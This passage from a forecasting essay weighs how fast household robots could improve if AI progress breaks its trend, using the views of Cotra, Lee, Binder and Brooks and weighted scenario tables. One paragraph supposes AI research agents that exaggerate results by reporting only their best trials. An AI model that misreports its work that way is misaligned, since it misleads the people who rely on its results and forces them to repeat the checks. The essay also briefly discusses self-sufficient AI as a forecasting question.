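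Binder doesn't expect hardware to hold such an AI back. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. These examples are good evidence that skilled work doesn't always need a hand full of touch sensors. However, those people had a lot of practice, and the cable passes some force back to the wearer's shoulder. An AI would probably need practice too, and practice with real objects takes time.

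### Experiments that need a robot

Cotra's reasoning can be applied to robots as a rough illustration. Suppose progress in robot skill depends on labour, computing and physical trials, and AI multiplies the labour by ten while the other two stay the same. If labour has a weight of one half, progress becomes 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5). With a weight of one third it becomes 2.2 times as fast, and with one fifth, 1.6 times. The right weight for robotics is unknown but presumably lower than for research done entirely on computers.

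Companies can run more trials by simulating them or by using many robots at once, so the number of trials need not stay fixed. Testing for wear is harder to speed up. If a joint has to last 10,000 hours, testing it day and night at normal load takes almost 14 months, however many copies a company tests side by side. Engineers can overload the joint to get an answer sooner, but that only reveals the kinds of wear that overloading accelerates.

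AI agents that exaggerate their research results would be a particular nuisance in robotics. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time, an agent that ran five sets of ten attempts and reported only the best set would have an 88% chance of reporting a perfect score. People would have to repeat the trials on real robots to check the result, which would use up much of the time the agent had saved.

A break in the trend is therefore likely to affect robot software first. New hands and joints would come later, even if AI designed them within hours.

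### Brooks's four time scales

Rodney Brooks separates a technology's progress into four time scales: research, hype, deployment and economic change. Driverless cars have been through research, hype and part of deployment. After almost forty years, people still do almost all the driving, so the economic change has hardly begun.

Faster research does little to shorten the later stages. Suppose a household robot needs six more years of research and then ten years to spread. If AI doubles the pace of research, the total falls from 16 years to 13. Doubling the pace again saves only another year and a half.

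In his discussion with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives an example of how slowly a working robot can spread (Cotra and Lee). Six years earlier he had visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company is far bigger now, but the robots are not everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, the human labour still needed and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

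Brooks's time scales come from technologies that people developed and deployed. AI could shorten deployment as well if it took over planning, customer support and regulatory paperwork. It would have more trouble shortening the months a family needs to decide whether to trust a machine near a baby.

### Robots that build robots

The third premise underlies forecasts of an "industrial explosion". Binder estimated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year if all of it were reinvested, or every 20 months if half went to people instead.

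Today's economy makes too few machines to start at that pace. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. At first, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery, so the prices of physical goods would rise. A break could therefore make robots more expensive for a while, just as they became much more useful.

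The calculation begins on the day AI can do all human work and doesn't estimate when that day will come. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder for the research organisation Forethought in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Someone who reposted the interview objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That criticism is fair, and Binder himself writes that no one knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

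He also assumes that the robots work well. In one example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, and it pays for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of human speed, the same robot would do $7.50 worth of work an hour. If every five robots needed one helper at $30 an hour, help would cost $6 an hour per robot, leaving $1.50. The robot would then take more than two years to pay for itself, and in that time it would wear out many sets of the touch-equipped hands now on sale.

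Robots would also save little time at first by building other robots, because most of the delay comes from building factories and expanding the supply of reducers, rather than from a shortage of workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. About 40,000 people could build those factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, while the car industry employs millions. Converting a car plant takes six to ten months, which can be quicker than building a new plant in Western countries. Denain and Rivière expect capable robots to speed up production after the first few waves of factories.

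Cotra and Lee disagree about when to expect "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems and robots that could keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

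Part of their disagreement is about the last few tasks. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of most jobs and people to do the rest. Binder is less worried about the remaining tasks, because if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Lee points out that these tasks are scattered, so if a machine at a mine in Chile needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. Lee also thinks that restarting the world's chip factories without their present staff could take decades, because much of what the staff know isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable.

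Household robots can get cheaper and better while people still staff every mine and factory, so Lee's dates for self-sufficiency are little evidence against a $20,000 tidying robot in 2036. Cotra's dates are some evidence for one, because she expects both robot minds and robot production to improve quickly.

### How the chance of a break adds up

If the chance of a break is h in each year, the chance of one within n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. When h is 5%, the chance is 40% within ten years and 64% within twenty.

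| Yearly chance | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2041 | By end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 26% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 54% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

Experts give very different yearly chances of a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes itself much better at AI research without needing more chips. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years, or between 3.5% and 7% a year. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%, or more than 20% a year.

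Both were talking about software. A break in robot skill also requires the second premise to be true, so someone who agrees with Erdil might choose a figure below 5% for robots. But robotics could have a breakthrough of its own, such as a much better way to learn from video. Five per cent is a reasonable middle value, but nobody has measured it.

A forecaster can doubt an explosion and still expect robots to improve quickly. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

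The date of a break matters as much as whether it happens. If the chance of a break is 5% a year, about a quarter of the breaks that come within ten years would come in the last three. A break in 2035 could improve robots that people already own, because companies can send them new software, but it would leave almost no time to design a better hand, test it and build a factory for it before the end of 2036. Five years is a sensible allowance for bringing out a new product at a household price, and the chance of a break in the first five years, early enough to leave that much time, is only 23%.

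The yearly chance of a break may also not be constant. Someone who reads METR's result as a sign that a break is near could assume a chance of 10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The ten-year total rises only from 40% to 47%, but the chance of a break by the end of 2031 nearly doubles, to 41%.

### An illustration: a tidying robot for $20,000

One way to forecast across a possible break is to describe a few paths, estimate the chance of the event on each, and average those chances, weighted by how likely each path is. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and the chances on each path are judgements.

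One question to forecast is whether, by the end of 2036, a robot costing $20,000 or less in today's money will succeed in nine out of ten attempts at tidying unfamiliar homes without a person controlling it.

- On the slow path, robots develop as driverless cars did, with each gain in reliability taking years. The chance of such a robot is 10%.
- On the steady path, the progress of the past few years continues without a break. The chance is 50%.
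- On the fast path, a break comes by the end of 2031, which leaves five years for testing and production. The chance is 95%.

Figure's September trial gives some idea of how much robots must improve on the steady path. If each task has 20 equally hard steps, the 56% success rate means that the robots failed at about 2.9% of steps. To finish 90% of tasks, they would have to fail at only about 0.5%, which is less than a fifth of that rate. If failures fall in proportion to prediction error, this would take about 30 times as much data with an α of 0.5, or about 280 times as much with an α of 0.3. Ten years may be enough, especially if training methods also improve, but lived-in homes will be harder than the houses Figure rented. The price condition is probably easier to meet, since NEO already sells for $20,000 and wheels cost less than legs.

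With weights of 30% for slow, 50% for steady and 20% for fast, the forecast is

0.30 × 10% + 0.50 × 50% + 0.20 × 95% = 47%

The 20% weight is slightly below the 23% chance of a break in AI by the end of 2031, because such a break might not carry over to robots. Other people would choose different weights.

| View | Slow | Steady | Fast | Chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: robots will follow driverless cars | 70% | 25% | 5% | 24% |
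| Middle | 30% | 50% | 20% | 47% |
| Optimistic: AI will soon automate its own research | 5% | 35% | 60% | 75% |

All three rows use the same chances for the robot on each path, so the whole gap between 24% and 75% comes from disagreement about which path the world is on.

As a rough check based on the record of past forecasts, we can double the five years Sergey Levine gave in 2025 for robots to run a home by themselves. That gives a median date of 2035 and a slightly better than even chance by the end of 2036. This is close to the 47% estimate, but partly by luck. Running a home is harder than tidying one, while the lack of a price limit makes Levine's forecast easier to meet.

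Averaging arrival dates instead of chances of arrival is a mistake. If the robot arrived in 2050 on the slow path, 2036 on the steady one and 2030 on the fast one, the middle weights would give an average of 2039. Only the steady path has it arriving near that year, and there it would already have been on sale for three years.

### Three tasks and two dates

The same method works for easier and harder tasks. For example, a single-task robot costing $1,000 or less might inspect the crawl space under an unfamiliar house, photographing every wall in nine out of ten attempts. It would need to move around but not handle anything. The cheapest quadrupeds already cost about $1,600, and three doublings of production at a 15% learning rate would lower that to about $980. The chance of having such a robot by 2036 is therefore high, even on the slow path.

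Near-human skill is at the other extreme. It means that some robot can do nine in ten of the manual tasks in ordinary homes and workshops, in places it hasn't seen before, about as fast and as reliably as a competent adult. The robot can have any price, and a laboratory machine counts. This probably requires much better hands, so even on the fast path the chance of reaching it by 2036 is only 50%.

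The weights for 2046 have to change because a break has more time to occur. The fast path now means a break by the end of 2041. In the middle view, the chance of no break in the first five years is 80%. If the yearly chance stays the same, the chance of no break in fifteen years is 0.8^3, or 51%, which leaves 49% for the fast path. Splitting the 51% between slow and steady in the old proportion gives weights of 19% slow, 32% steady and 49% fast. In the same order, the cautious weights become 63/23/14 and the optimistic ones 1/5/94.

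| Task and date | Chance on slow / steady / fast path | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic | Effect of moving ten points of weight from slow to fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl-space inspector, 2036 | 70 / 90 / 98% | 76% | 86% | 94% | 2.8 points |
| Tidying robot, 2036 | 10 / 50 / 95% | 24% | 47% | 75% | 8.5 points |
| Near-human skill, 2036 | 1 / 5 / 50% | 4% | 13% | 32% | 4.9 points |
| Crawl-space inspector, 2046 | 90 / 98 / 99% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 0.9 points |
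| Tidying robot, 2046 | 40 / 90 / 98% | 60% | 84% | 97% | 5.8 points |
| Near-human skill, 2046 | 5 / 30 / 85% | 22% | 52% | 81% | 8.0 points |

The last column is a tenth of the difference between the chances on the fast and slow paths, so it shows which forecasts depend most on how fast AI progresses. Someone planning to sell inspection robots can mostly ignore that question, because the robot is likely on every path. The forecasts most sensitive to the weights on the paths are the tidying robot in 2036 and near-human skill in 2046. The tidying robot depends on the weights less by 2046, because even slow progress will have had twenty years to produce one.

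The forecast for near-human skill by 2036 looks less sensitive because the cautious and optimistic views differ by only 28 points, but the optimistic figure is about seven times the cautious one. That ratio may matter more than the gap to a government deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely but enormous change.

Forecasters can also disagree about the chances on each path. If the tidying robot had only a 30% chance by 2036 on the steady path, the middle forecast would fall from 47% to 37%. For someone who puts half the weight on steady progress, studying robot reliability is therefore about as useful as studying the odds of a break.

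The 2046 figures depend heavily on how the weights change over time. If the middle view kept its 2036 weights, the chance of near-human skill by 2046 would be 34% instead of 52%. The optimistic figure of 81% is probably too high given the optimistic view's own assumptions, because the calculation keeps the yearly chance of a break constant. Someone who gives a break a 60% chance by 2031 does so because current methods seem about to succeed, and should lower the yearly chance if 2031 passes without one.

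### Changing the weights as evidence arrives

A forecaster can decide in advance how much a piece of evidence should change the weights. Suppose an independent test takes place in unfamiliar, lived-in homes by the end of 2028, and the chance that any robot finishes at least 80% of its tidying tasks is 20% on the slow path, 60% on the steady path and 95% on the fast path. Multiplying each chance by the path's middle weight gives 6%, 30% and 19%, for an overall chance of 55%.

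If a robot passes, dividing each figure by that total gives new weights of 11%, 55% and 35%, and the forecast for the tidying robot by 2036 rises from 47% to 61%. If every robot fails, the same steps give weights of 53%, 44% and 2%, and the forecast falls to 30%.

Evidence is good when it is much more likely on one path than on another. Checking Erdil's laundry prediction for 2027 would help to distinguish slow progress from steady progress, but it would hardly distinguish steady progress from a break, because the prediction is likely to come true on both paths. Repeating Epoch AI's test would better distinguish those two. If an AI working alone invented a training method as good as the human one, and reported its results honestly, the fast path would deserve more weight.

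Cotra and Lee suggest evidence from the robots themselves. Cotra would like graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. She also wants someone to count how many people it takes to keep the current AI population running, which she guesses is tens of millions, and track how fast that number falls. Lee would watch the cost of humanoids and how easily owners can repair them. He expects specialised machines with human helpers to remain cheaper, so if companies start using general-purpose humanoids for a growing share of jobs, he will take it as an early sign that his dates are too late.
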